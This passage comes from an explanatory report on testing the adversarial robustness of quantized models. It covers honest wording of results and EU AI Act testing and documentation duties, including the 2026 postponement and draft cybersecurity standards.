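| Unknown | Vendor's compiler version |
| Retest | After any change in the retest list |

The report should give the results for each attack as well as the combined figure. Croce and colleagues recount that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences, was criticised for averaging performance over attacks instead of reporting the worst case, testing defences under threat models that their training had not covered, and using excessively large perturbations. Averaging is especially misleading in a transfer test, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If one attack leaves a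 model with 10% accuracy and four failed attacks leave it with 80%, the average is 66%.

The wording should match the evidence.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old adversarial inputs mostly fail on the INT8 model | "Inputs made on the original model transfer poorly" | "Quantization improves robustness" |
| Strong attacks on a simulation only | "The simulated INT8 model had 48% robust accuracy under these attacks" | "The device has 48% robust accuracy" |
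| Native tests with fresh attacks and a 2-point loss | "On this device, we measured a loss of 2 points (0.5–3.5)" | "The defence survives quantization" |
| A small test with no significant change | "The data allow a loss of up to 6 points" | "Quantization has no effect" |
| No failures in 300 independent prompts | "The failure rate on prompts of this kind is probably below 1%" | "The model resists jailbreaks" |
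| A valid proof for the deployed arithmetic | "No change within the budget alters these labels" | "The model is secure" |

Rehman and Shafique's statement of limits is a good model for the rest of the report. They restrict their conclusions to one brain-signal dataset, two networks, one form of pruning, symmetric INT8 quantization and digital gradient attacks, and make no claim about other accelerators or physical attacks.

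### Official requirements

In the European Commission's online text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 15* requires systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy, perturbation budget or attack method, and it does not mention number formats or hardware. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

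*Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which supports fixing the pass threshold in advance. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Testing the full-precision checkpoint arguably does not meet this requirement if customers receive an INT8 model, but the article does not settle the point. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

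The documentation rules come closer to requiring a configuration record. *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, known circumstances that may affect those levels, and the hardware resources the system needs. *Annex IV* requires technical documentation covering software and firmware versions, the intended hardware, the computing resources used for testing, and signed and dated test reports. A reader could therefore discover that the provider used a data-centre GPU to test a model meant for a camera chip. But the annex does not require the test hardware to match the intended hardware, and does not mention quantization, compilers or batch size.

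Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Retesting therefore depends on what counts as a substantial modification. *Recital 128* includes any change that may affect compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. It does not mention a move from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, but this could plausibly qualify, particularly if fresh attacks show a large loss of robustness.

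Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. National Law Review reports that this amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

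Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail. The amendment cites delays in preparing them as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft European standard, went out for comment in May 2026. According to DIN, the German standards body, it covers adversarial examples and gives objective criteria for judging whether a security measure achieves its goal. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists it as under development.

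ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a finished standard that covers deep neural networks and generative AI. EVS, the Estonian standards body, notes that it is not designed for academics who build systems only for research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It gives testers common terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, but does not provide a test procedure or specify which configuration to attack.

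Until there is a standard, a buyer can write the configuration into the contract. The provider would attach the full record and file hash to the signed test report and agree to repeat the attacks after any change on the retest list.
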